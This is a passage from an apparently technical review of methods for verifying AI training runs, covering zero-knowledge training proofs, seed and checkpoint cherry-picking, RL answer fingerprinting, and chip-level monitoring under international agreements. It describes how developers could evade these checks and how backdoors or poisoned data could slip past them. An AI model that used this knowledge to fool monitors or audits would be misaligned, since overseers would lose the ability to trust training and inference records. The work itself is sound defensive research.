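The circuit checks its constants against the manifest. When the researchers deliberately changed the learning rate or an optimizer constant during a run, the proof failed immediately.

The protocol can draw batches publicly or privately. In public mode, a shared seed and the step number determine each batch, and anyone can recompute which entries it contains. In private mode, the developer uses a secret number and proves that every example belongs to the dataset without revealing which one it is. Private mode increases proving time by about 6 percent. An attacker program that tried to guess whether an example was in a hidden batch did no better than chance.

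The manifest can also set quotas. In the experiments, an epoch could include at most 600 medical examples, 900 financial ones and 1,800 safety ones. The circuit counts the examples by their tags, and the proof for an epoch is valid only if every count stays within its quota. No run exceeded a quota. An auditor can later ask how much medical text the run used without seeing the text itself.

For an English dataset of 200,000 instructions and answers, with up to 2,048 tokens in each text, the paper reports:

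| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per step | 16.8 s | 31.2 s |
| Memory for proving | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Change in ROUGE-L, a score for summaries | −0.12 points | −0.18 points |
| Time to verify the final proof | 0.18 s | 0.18 s |

The loss of quality is small compared with ordinary LoRA training. Doubling the length of the texts raised the proving time at rank 8 to 40 seconds. Merging 10,000 single-step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, but producing them one after another at rank 8 would take 47 hours. The final proof is about 4 megabytes.

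These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't identify the fine-tuned model or give its size. Its account of the run length is also inconsistent. One epoch over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the paper gives 10,000.

The protocol itself also has a weakness, because its circuit accepts any result within a tolerance that covers rounding and approximated functions. A developer can choose a convenient result inside that tolerance, as it can with an inexact replay. The paper argues that a developer can't exploit the tolerance because the circuit enforces it at every step, but enforcing the tolerance doesn't prevent this choice. ZKAudit's rounding rule is safer in this respect because it allows only one answer.

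The developer also keeps some control over the seed. In private mode, the developer picks the secret number and can try many before starting the run. The public seed has the same problem unless a beacon generates it after the developer has published the digests.

### ZKAudit and the order of the data

ZKAudit restricts the developer's choice of randomness more tightly. The developer commits to each example separately and sorts the commitments by value, so it can't choose their order. Public random bits then determine the order in which training uses the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues included this rule to stop developers from planting hidden behaviour through the data order.

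ZKAudit also has a version that needs no outside source of randomness. It takes its random bits from the root of the dataset's Merkle tree and hashes the root repeatedly to get more. Like the dataset-derived seed of 2023, this stops a developer from fitting a different dataset to a finished run, but it doesn't prevent seed grinding. It may even make grinding easier, because each commitment needs a salt and a new salt changes the root. The developer could get as many data orders as it wanted without altering a single example, whereas the 2023 protocol let it vary only a 32-bit number for a given dataset. In both versions of ZKAudit, the developer can also try many settings in private and prove only the run it prefers.

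Once the data and weights are committed, the developer can prove answers to particular questions about them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried a copyright audit on 1,020 photographs of flowers. The proof shows that every training image differs from the rights holder's image, as judged by features that a neural network extracts. They put the cost at $108, or about ten cents an image. The fixed-point version of the classifier reached 79.7 percent accuracy, compared with 80.4 percent for ordinary training.

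However, the flower audit covers only fine-tuning. The proof would still be valid if the developer had started from a model pretrained on the image.

### What it costs to prove training

Proving times vary greatly with the type of model and the precision of the arithmetic. ZKAudit took 47.5 seconds to prove one update on one image with MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, at a scale factor of 4,096. At a scale factor of 32,768, it took 328 seconds, because each doubling of the scale factor doubles the size of the lookup tables. Verification took about a hundredth of a second in both cases.

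Reported speeds differ for zkDL, an earlier system for proving training. Its developers reported less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights, while *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds for the same size. Both figures overstate what zkDL could do for a language model because, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out, it doesn't handle the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities.

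*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, from 2024, needs about 15 minutes per training iteration on the image classifier VGG-11. For large language models, the best comparison is VeriLoRA, which proves one LoRA step on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 29 days. A developer who has saved the state before each step can prove many steps in parallel on different machines, but the total computation stays the same.

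Some researchers reduce the computation by proving something about the finished model instead. Bell and colleagues do this for simple models with a single best solution, where the gradient is zero. The developer proves that the gradient is close to zero, and the verifier doesn't need to know how training reached that point. Bell and colleagues took 3 hours on a laptop to prove that a small classifier met a differential privacy guarantee, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method that checked the training steps. This shortcut doesn't work for deep networks, which have many possible end points.

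In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to a language model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the developer commits first, it can't tune the model to those texts. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long its training lasted. Liang and colleagues call this a zero-knowledge proof of training, but it proves nothing about the data, settings or seed that produced the model.

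### Progress on proving inference

Inference is easier to prove than training, and the methods for proving it are further advanced. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a given response came from it. A customer can then tell if a routing service has substituted a cheaper model. FlashProve handles mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

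A training step also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and an optimizer update. The weights change at every step, so the developer has to commit to new ones each time. Even if FlashProve's ratio applied to training, proving every step of a $100 million run would cost $7 billion to $9.5 billion. The ratio for training is probably much higher. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, quotes an estimated ratio of about 500,000 for existing methods.

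Proofs of inference would be useful alongside proofs of training. A training proof ends with a digest of the final weights, but someone who uses the model only through an online service can't tell whether those weights produced the answers. A proof of inference would show that each answer came from the weights matching the digest.

### A plan for the largest runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that existing methods are impractical because they try to prove everything, using whole-number arithmetic that the developer's chips don't normally use. Their June 2026 proposal combines zero-knowledge proofs with spot checks. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the dataset and a secret specification that includes the architecture and random seeds. During training, the developer publishes digests of six intermediate results per layer at every step. An outside device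 records digests of the traffic between machines to confirm that the computation took place.

The auditor later picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer reruns the step and proves that those entries follow from the committed weights, data and specification. The circuit imitates the chip's floating-point arithmetic, so the developer doesn't have to train in a different number format, but does have to use deterministic software.

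Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, before counting the proofs, the changes to training would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly for determinism. Checking sampled entries throughout one training step takes about 26 trillion constraints, or about seven hours at the billion constraints per second they assume for 1,024 GPUs. Checking a single layer takes three and a half minutes. An auditor would therefore have to limit most challenges to small parts of a step.

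The savings come from checking only a sample, so the auditor can miss errors. With 4,605 random entries, the auditor is practically certain to notice an error that affects 1 percent of a result, but has only a 37 percent chance of noticing one that affects 0.01 percent. If the auditor challenges only a few steps, a single undeclared batch will probably go unnoticed, just as it would with ordinary replay. The main advantage over replay is that the developer can keep its architecture, data and weights secret.

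Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, or mid-2029, and list 13 problems that remain to be solved. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the method that computes the gradients, in a chip's native arithmetic. They know of no such proof for a full language model, and their first target is a model with one million weights. They acknowledge that the protocol would need redesigning if that fails. The estimate therefore seems optimistic, although sampling should keep the proofs from growing in proportion to the model.

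### What a valid proof doesn't establish

A training proof shows that the committed inputs produced the committed weights, but not that the inputs are labelled correctly. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a patient record tagged "general" counts towards the general quota, and the proof remains valid. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit can't stop poisoned data, and that an auditor also needs evidence of where the data came from and how the developer processed them. They suggest proofs for database queries and preprocessing. Those would show that the developer copied the database faithfully, but somebody would still have to vouch for its contents. A hospital or publisher could do so by signing its records before the developer receives them.

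A proof also doesn't show how many runs the developer did, so preventing selective reporting still requires a registry of planned runs and a seed from a beacon. The circuit can include the rule that derives the seed from the commitment and the beacon value, so the verifier can confirm that the developer followed it without seeing the settings. If the model is supposed to start from random weights, the circuit can also derive those from the seed, which rules out hidden earlier training.

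The proof also depends on the circuit being correct. Suppose the programmer in the one-weight example forgot to require that R lie between 0 and 19. The developer could then choose B = −100 and R = 2,546, and the middle equation would still hold, but the new weight would be 600 instead of 473. By choosing B freely at each step, the developer could move the weight wherever it liked and still produce valid proofs. Honest runs wouldn't reveal the mistake, since their proofs would pass as usual.

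Deliberate violations, such as the altered learning rates described above, can expose missing constraints, but only where testers think to look. Machine-checked proofs can also rule out errors that testers did not anticipate. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, describes using Claude to write Lean proofs of the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero-knowledge to existing proof systems. These proofs confirm that the theorems follow from their assumptions. Ruling out the error in the one-weight example would also require a formal definition of the training step and a proof that the circuit accepts only computations that match it.

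For the frontier proposal, that definition would have to include the chip's arithmetic, so each type of GPU would need its own constraints. Honest developers will complain about constraints that are too strict or wrong, because their proofs will fail, but probably only developers looking for a way to cheat will notice a missing constraint. The verifier therefore needs to publish the circuit and pay outsiders to attack it before relying on any proof.

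## Runs whose data and settings change along the way: reinforcement learning and mid-run adjustments

A commitment made before training can cover only what the developer already knows. During a long run, engineers change settings when something breaks or progress slows. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data during the run, so there is no finished dataset to hash beforehand. Because both practices are routine, a developer often can't commit to a complete list of data and settings in advance. It can still commit to how it will make its choices, and prove when it made each one.

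### OPT-175B and its restarts

Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, is an early and unusually well-documented example. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple plan in which the learning rate would rise over the first 2,000 steps and then fall steadily to a tenth of its peak. The actual run, on 992 GPUs, did not go as planned. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team removed more than 100 machines from service.

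The loss also diverged several times, meaning the model's errors suddenly grew. The team then went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. Early in the run, it cut the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. It also tried a simpler optimizer, changed back when progress stalled, and moved to a newer version of the training software. Meta published the team's logbook along with the models.

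The team at Meta picked restart points partly by whether the activations in the final layer shrank afterwards, so it chose among continuations based on their results. Its aim was stability, but a developer who chose by test score would leave the same kind of record. If each of the 35 manual restarts had offered a choice between two checkpoints, the run could have taken 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, different paths. No developer would have enough compute to explore more than a few of them, but an outside verifier can't tell how many the developer tried.

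Without deterministic software, restarting a run gives a different result even if no setting changes. A developer who dislikes the results of the last few thousand steps could therefore claim that a machine was faulty and run those steps again.

### Changes in other open runs

Mid-run changes remain common. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model whose developers replaced the data mixture after 210,000 steps and 7.05 trillion tokens. They kept the weights, discarded the optimizer's running averages, and raised the learning rate again from near zero over 1,000 steps. A verifier who replayed the first steps of the new phase with the old running averages would get the wrong weights and might suspect fraud. The training transcript therefore has to record such changes as exactly as any other setting.

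Some developers change settings in response to test scores. In *Gaperon* (2025), which covers three English-French models, the team watched benchmark results during training and, when scores stalled, divided the learning rate by about 3.2 (the square root of ten) or switched to another data mixture. *MiniLingua* (2025) cut the learning rate to a fifth after 40,000 steps at the peak rate because improvements were slowing. This is sensible engineering, but it makes final scores harder to interpret, because a benchmark that has guided training is no longer an independent test.

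Published records can also leave out failures. *Memory^3* (2024) reports that its developers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a smaller learning rate whenever the loss diverged badly, and that the paper's loss curve omits these divergences. Another developer could show the same smooth curve without disclosing any of this, and every remaining segment would still pass replay.

Smaller runs can avoid the problem. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports training a Tamil language model on 50 billion tokens in about 148 hours without a restart. But the learning-rate schedule didn't fix the length of the run in advance, so a full commitment would have needed a separate entry for the stopping point.

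### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then produces the next attempts, so the data at each step depend on all the earlier steps.

In principle, a short commitment could still bind the developer to all the data in a reinforcement learning run before that data exists. If the arithmetic were exact and the timing fixed, the starting weights, problems, code and seed would determine every answer the model writes during training. The largest public test of verification in this kind of training met neither condition.

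*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained an existing model, QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion weights, on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. Outside contributors used whatever hardware they had to generate the model's answers. A trusted cluster updated the weights and sent each new version to the contributors. Sending took 14 minutes on average, so to avoid waiting, the cluster trained on answers generated with weights that were at least two steps old.

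Each round used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. The training method compares each answer's score with the average for its group of 16. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the correct answers (0.75 above average) and discourages the wrong ones (0.25 below). If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the group provides no training signal. The system therefore dropped such groups and kept collecting answers until the remaining groups filled a batch.

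The contributors used about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, so a verifier who replayed only the weight updates would leave over four fifths of the run's computation unchecked.

### A seed formula against cherry-picking

Contributors might prefer easy problems, or problems they had already solved. Jaghouar and colleagues prevented this by fixing each contributor's selection of problems with the formula

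seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step.

For instance, a machine with the address 5,000 that has already submitted twice in step 12 gets the seed 60,002. (Real addresses are much longer.) A validator runs the same selection program with that seed and checks that the submitted answers belong to the problems it selects. If a file fails this or any other check, the system penalizes the machine that sent it and removes that machine from the pool.

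However, the formula is predictable, so someone with several addresses could work out in advance which problems each would draw, then submit answers only from the addresses with easy ones. Hashing the address together with a beacon value that appears just before each step would prevent this. The system would also have to count missing submissions against a contributor, since otherwise people could wait for the draw and submit only when they got easy problems.

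The formula also protects Prime Intellect only against the contributors, because Prime Intellect trusted its own cluster and validators. An outsider who doubts the developer's training claim has to worry about choices made on the trusted side, including which valid files went into each batch. The contents of a batch depended partly on which machines returned their answers first. The system recorded an event on a public ledger for every uploaded file, so a developer could commit to using the first valid files in ledger order and to keeping digests of the groups it dropped. A verifier could then confirm that the developer dropped only groups with identical scores.

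Prime Intellect no longer relied on anonymous contributors for its next large model. *INTELLECT-3* describes a model with 106 billion weights, which the company trained over two months on 512 GPUs. The company managed the cluster itself, so it presumably had less need to police the choice of problems. According to the announcement, scores were still rising and training would continue with more emphasis on tasks in which the model acts as an agent, so the company chose this change of data after seeing results.

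A model that searches the web during training learns partly from pages the developer doesn't control, and no seed can reproduce a page that has since changed. The developer has to save and hash each response as it arrives, and the verifier has to trust that record or get the website to sign it.

### Checking the answers on different hardware

The contributors' chips rounded differently, so a validator couldn't expect to regenerate the same text. Jaghouar and colleagues used TOPLOC, in which the contributor's program recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity while writing an answer. The validator fed the finished answer through the correct model and compared the resulting activity with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences. A model can read a finished text much faster than it can write one, because it can process all the tokens at once. With random sampling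 of submissions, checks typically took less than a minute.

The fingerprint in *TOPLOC* (2025) stores the 128 largest activations at every 32nd token as 128 coefficients of a polynomial. At two bytes per coefficient, the fingerprint averages 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes per token for saving all the final activations of a model with 8 billion weights.

The validators also looked for signs that a smaller model had written the text. Tokens sampled from the large model usually have a high probability under that model, while another model's text contains more tokens with a probability near zero. To catch contributors who cut answers short to save computation, the validators required each answer to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token with a probability above 0.1.

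These checks still leave a developer some choice over the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) points out that matching activations show that a text is consistent with a model, but not that the model's sampling procedure produced it. Someone could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and submit a valid fingerprint. The probability checks make this harder, but they don't stop a developer from generating hundreds of answers and keeping the ones it likes. If a developer claims to reward only correctness but secretly keeps only the correct answers that also praise its products, every recorded score will be right, and the model may still learn to promote those products.

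The solution is to also fix the random numbers used to pick each token. In one common sampling method, the seed produces a number u between 0 and 1, and the program picks the first token at which the running total of probabilities exceeds u. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the running totals are 0.50, 0.80 and 1. If u is 0.62, the program picks the second token. If the validator's chip computes 0.501 and 0.299 for the first two probabilities, it still picks the second token. The choice would differ only if u fell between 0.500 and 0.501, which happens about once in a thousand tokens.

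A validator can therefore check nearly every token in the recorded text against the seed. With that much noise, an honest record of a 10,000-token answer would have about ten mismatches, all at places where the choice between tokens was very close. A dishonest developer could still choose freely at those ten places. Rinberg and colleagues studied how to stop thieves from hiding stolen weights in a model's answers, and found that their version of this check slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200 on a model with 30 billion weights.

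### Making generation and training agree exactly

Removing the remaining freedom requires exact arithmetic, which developers now have their own reason to want. Reinforcement learning computes the probability of each token twice, once when the model writes the answer and again when the trainer calculates the update. The two programs that do these calculations normally split the work among chips differently, so their results differ slightly even with the same weights. Jaghouar and colleagues recomputed the contributors' probabilities on their own cluster because the originals weren't numerically stable.

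*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a model with about 30 billion weights. For a typical token, the mismatch was 65 to 96 percent as large as the change from a whole training step. The ordinary run improved until about step 220 and then collapsed, with accuracy on a mathematics contest falling from 34.3 to 2.2 percent by step 300. A run without the mismatch kept improving. The comparison is between single runs, but it suggests that the mismatch can ruin training as well as complicate audits.

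*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) cites two earlier attempts to remove the mismatch: a November 2025 project that made the generation program vLLM and the training program TorchTitan agree to the last bit, and a 2026 conference paper on keeping results identical when the number of chips sharing a calculation changes. Such methods usually make both programs add numbers in the same order. Zhu and colleagues report that this can reduce training throughput by up to 91 percent, because neither program can then use its fastest arrangement.

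Their own system, UNIMATCH, makes the order of addition irrelevant. Where possible, each chip computes complete results, so there are no partial sums to add. Elsewhere, the system converts the partial sums to whole numbers before adding them, which gives the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available space. Each step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as in the unmodified programs.

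With this kind of arithmetic, a verifier could check every token against the committed seed without allowing for near-ties between tokens, even if it divided the work among its chips differently from the trainer. The guarantee covers only the token probabilities, though. Some gradients still depend on how the trainer splits long texts among chips, so replaying the weight updates exactly would require at least the same split. Zhu and colleagues built the system for one generation of Nvidia chips.

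### A fresh seed for each batch

These pieces allow a commitment that grows with the run. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the problems, the scoring program and the rules for forming batches. At each step t it then does the following:

1. It publishes a digest of the current weights, Wₜ.
2. It waits for the next beacon value, Rₜ.
3. It computes the seed sₜ = H(c, H(Wₜ), Rₜ), where c is the original commitment.
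4. It uses sₜ to choose the problems and to sample every token of the answers.
5. It publishes a digest of the answers and their scores before updating the weights.

A beacon that produces a value every three seconds would hardly slow a run like INTELLECT-2, where the cluster took about 22 minutes to train on each round of answers.

A single beacon value at the start would also stop the developer from choosing its seed, but the developer could then compute all the later seeds in advance. It could privately try several settings for the next thousand steps, then go back and use the best one. If each batch needs a new beacon value, private trials can't show which settings will get lucky in the official run.

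### Committing to a rule

A developer can't know when the loss will spike, but it can decide in advance how to respond. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in a run by Gensyn, which also developed the reproducible operators discussed earlier. If the gradient's length exceeded 5, the program skipped five steps. This happened twice in 80,957 steps, at lengths of 5.78 and 6.88. Anyone can replay those two steps, measure the gradient and confirm that the rule applied.

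The report also shows why the commitment should cover the code, not just a description of the rule. It lists a gradient of length 7.06 at step 247 that didn't trigger a skip. Presumably the program exempted the early warm-up phase, but the written rule contains no such exception, so a verifier working from the text would have flagged an honest run.

Gensyn's exact arithmetic also kept restarts from serving as second attempts. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each beginning at a saved checkpoint. The program repeated some steps after each restart, and Donaghy and colleagues compared the new hashes with the old ones.

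The data order didn't depend on the number of GPUs either. The seed and the list of source files fixed a single sequence of text windows, and the number of GPUs determined only which GPU loaded each window. Window 100 goes to GPU 4 when there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 20 when there are 40, but its place in the training order is the same.

The reproducible software ran about five times slower than standard software. It had to produce matching results on very different types of chip, which most audits would not require.

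Gensyn also had an earlier run in which the gradients grew slowly from about 116 billion tokens onwards, and Gensyn changed the design before the released run. The report discloses this, but replaying the released run wouldn't have revealed it. Releasing the code with the finished model, as Gensyn did, lets anyone check that the run followed the rule, but doesn't prove that the rule was set before the run.

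Developers could write many other decisions as rules. The practice in *Gaperon* might become the rule "If the average benchmark score hasn't risen over the last 100 billion tokens, divide the learning rate by √10." A verifier could compute the scores from the committed checkpoints and confirm when each change happened. The rule would also make clear that benchmark scores were used to adjust the training run.

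### A learning-rate cut after a loss spike

Rules can't anticipate everything, so developers also need a log of amendments. Each entry would record the checkpoint from which training resumes, the old and new settings, the reason for the change, and the results the team had already seen. The developer would publish a digest of the entry before resuming, then derive the next data order from a later beacon value. The log would also keep the digests of any abandoned checkpoints.

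Suppose a developer plans 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00012 and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. At step 45,600 the loss jumps from 2.1 to 4. The developer returns to step 45,000 and finishes the run at half the learning rate. What a verifier can conclude depends on what the developer published, and when:

| Published | What the verifier can confirm | What the developer could still have done |
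|---|---|---|
| The settings used, after the run | The last 5,000 steps follow from the lower rate | Tried many rates and data orders and kept the best result |
| A log entry, before training resumed | The spike was real, and the choice came before the official continuation | Compared rates in private and logged the best one |
| A rule, before the run | The spike met the threshold, and the rule required this checkpoint and this rate | Tuned the rule in private before the run |

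One such rule would be "If the average loss over 100 steps exceeds the average over the previous 1,000 by more than 0.5, return to the latest checkpoint at least 500 steps before the spike and halve the learning rate."

Suppose final test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and halving the learning rate really adds 0.3 points. A developer who tries ten continuations at the lower rate and keeps the best gains about 0.9 points from luck and 0.3 from the lower rate. If it publishes the change only afterwards, it can report the whole 1.2 points and describe the change as an emergency repair. Replaying the run can't distinguish this from an honest cut. If the developer instead has to log the change first and continue with a fresh data order, it should expect to gain only the 0.3 points.

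The verifier should replay the steps around every spike instead of relying on random sampling to catch them. Otherwise a developer could falsify a step to create a spike and use it to justify a restart. Spikes are rare enough that this takes little computation. The verifier also has to count the entries, just as it counts registered runs.

A developer can still compare continuations privately under both the log and the rule, but doing so takes a lot of computing power. Running ten 5,000-step trial continuations takes as much computation as the entire run, so a verifier who can account for the developer's chips might notice them.

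## Checking frontier training under an international agreement

Proposals for checking AI development under an international agreement tend to start with the hardware, because private trial runs need chips and governments can count chips more easily than training runs. Replay is least practical in this setting, since the largest runs occupy thousands of chips for months. The motive to cheat is also strongest, since a state that secretly broke the rules might gain a military advantage over one that kept them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that rules applying above a certain amount of training computation currently rely on what developers report, because nobody has a technical means of checking.

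In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

### Weight snapshots and chip inspections

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an inspection system inspired by the one for nuclear materials. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a shard of the weights. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy the shard to the developer's storage and keep a hash of it. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before a copy.

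Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the shard and a transcript of the training that produced it. The inspectors would also check the chips for tampering, since an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's safeguards but will usually leave visible damage.

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to about 10²⁵ operations, and a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips secretly does a run twice that size. The half above the limit takes about 115,000 chip-days, so finishing it within 30 days occupies about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of the total. In 30 days, 95 percent of those chips log at least one snapshot. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6 percent chance of exposing the violation, and inspecting 63 chips a month gives a 90 percent chance of finding it. Shavit estimates that policing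 a limit of this size across ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The snapshots would also help detect seed grinding, because they leave evidence of runs the developer never registered. A secret trial on 1,000 of the 100,000 chips for ten days would leave about 1,000 snapshots, and the 63 monthly inspections would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of them. Shavit would require a transcript for every run on a sampled chip, however small, since a single shard doesn't show how large its run was.

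### The transcript problem

Shavit's transcript includes the hyperparameters and the random seed along with the data and checkpoints. An agreement might restrict these settings, so they matter for more than replaying the training. One of Shavit's examples is a rule that a model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code generation must not exceed a set score on certain tests. A developer that misreported its settings could hide a violation of such a rule.

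Shavit defined the task of checking such a record and called it Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It resembles the later Proof-of-Training-Data, but the verifier must also detect substantially false training settings. Forging a record must take more computation than any cheater is likely to use.

Shavit left this problem unsolved but suggested two uses for commitments. One deals with a developer who splits a long run into several short ones, so that each could fall below the limit on computation, and passes off the final weights of each run as the random starting weights of the next. This fails if starting weights must come from a short seed and a known generator, because a 64-bit seed can produce only 2⁶⁴ sets of weights, and a trained model is almost certainly not among them.

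The other option is to have the chip log a hash of the settings and training batches before the run. Any later snapshot then has to match a plan the developer made before it could know what the snapshot would contain. Shavit couldn't see how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before the run. Committing to each batch as the run produces it would partly solve this problem.

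Shavit later developed a dataset-derived seed with Choi and Duvenaud. It protects against forged data much better than against forged settings, which is a serious weakness for an agreement that restricts settings.

### Recording traffic between existing chips

Shavit's scheme depends on features that many chips already in use lack. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to combine several kinds of evidence, so that an agreement wouldn't depend on any one of them. They describe six layers of verification:

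- security features inside the chips;
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Replay would be used alongside the sensors. A small, physically secured cluster reruns samples of the declared work, using the declared data and code, which would have to include the seeds and settings. Power readings show whether the declared work accounts for everything the data centre did. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial replay as an important open problem. They expect determined states to find ways around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how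 loyal they are.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from 2026, develops the network taps into a system that rival states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months. The taps hash the traffic in and out of a group of AI chips, sign the hashes and send only those to the verifier. The developer stores the traffic or whatever is needed to reproduce it. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must load the matching traffic into a sealed evaluation environment inside its own facility. Computers there repeat the recorded work, check it against the rules and release an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

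The draft's title refers to an obstacle in arms control. Researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both parties to a nuclear treaty could trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft instead proposes that each side check the other's devices. The verifier relies on the taps, but an optical splitter gives the developer a copy of their output, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving the building. In the evaluation environment, a fast, untrusted chip repeats a computation without receiving the developer's claimed result. A much simpler device, which the verifier trusts, then compares the two results.

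This design uses seeds and settings to replay the computation. The developer has to avoid arithmetic that depends on timing and record whatever affects the exact numerical results, including the batch size and the seed for any step that involves random choices. The draft doesn't require the developer to commit to any of this before the run, so the traffic records alone wouldn't prevent seed grinding. An agreement could add a beacon seed and a registered plan without changing the taps.

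Training is harder to monitor in this way than inference. An inference group can be as small as a few hundred chips, and mostly prompts, answers and files cross its boundary. During training, chips constantly exchange gradients, so either the monitored group may have to be as large as the whole cluster, or the taps have to handle an enormous volume of data, probably by recording random samples.

### Whether to start with inference

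This difference is the main reason for inference-only verification, a strategy of checking that monitored chips only run approved models. It is the first stage of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the plan would put at least 98.5 percent of China's chips in data centres that the American government can audit, and vice versa, using technology that is one to two years away. Verified training would come later, so the first stage does not involve the seed and settings of a training run, although replaying an answer exactly still requires the seed used to sample its tokens.

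Supporters of this order can use blunt physical measures. Plan A would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips during training and limit traffic on the slower one. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second for each rack, sending the gradient for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training exchanges gradients every few seconds. However, a developer could compress the updates a hundredfold, cutting the transfer time to 17 minutes, and send them only every 30 steps. If 30 steps take five minutes, the run would last at least three times as long but still be possible, so a bandwidth limit alone may not be enough.

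*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses two further measures. Inspectors could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new checkpoints disappear before the developer can finish copying them to other servers, or recompute a sample of the outputs, so that almost no hidden data can leave with them. It argues that any one such measure would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. Its guess is that finding a way around them would take at least a year, unless AI itself greatly speeds up the research. That exception is worrying because fear of automated AI research is a large part of why people want an agreement, and the monitored chips could keep running models that do such research.

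Proofs of inference would also suit this approach. Anthropic suggests that tools like FlashProve could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) accepts that inference-only checks are useful but warns against putting most technical and political effort into them. Lui doesn't propose concentrating on training checks instead, but argues that inference-only checks support only a complete pause on training. Checks on training are technically harder, but they would let some training continue within agreed limits. A complete ban would also block training that makes models safer, and a state that wanted to resume any training would have to leave the agreement or trust the other side.

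The case for waiting is that the training checks don't work yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) makes a similar point about verification tools in general. If governments paused training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, and it would be easier to reopen them for inference than for training.

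AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that an agreement doesn't have to wait for new technology, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This could start much sooner than the technical schemes, but it would expose more secrets than any of them. Auditors would also need to check whether the files they see belong to the run in question. Published digests would help with this, even without new hardware.

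Starting with inference seems reasonable, but it only postpones the questions about training. Somebody has to decide which models to approve, and tests of a finished model may miss a backdoor that a training record would help to find. That record has to be made during the run. Shavit suggested in 2023 that responsible companies could already publish hashed transcripts of their large runs. A developer who does this now preserves evidence for checks that may not exist for several years, and for now it requires only storage and some engineering.

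### Replaying one step in a thousand

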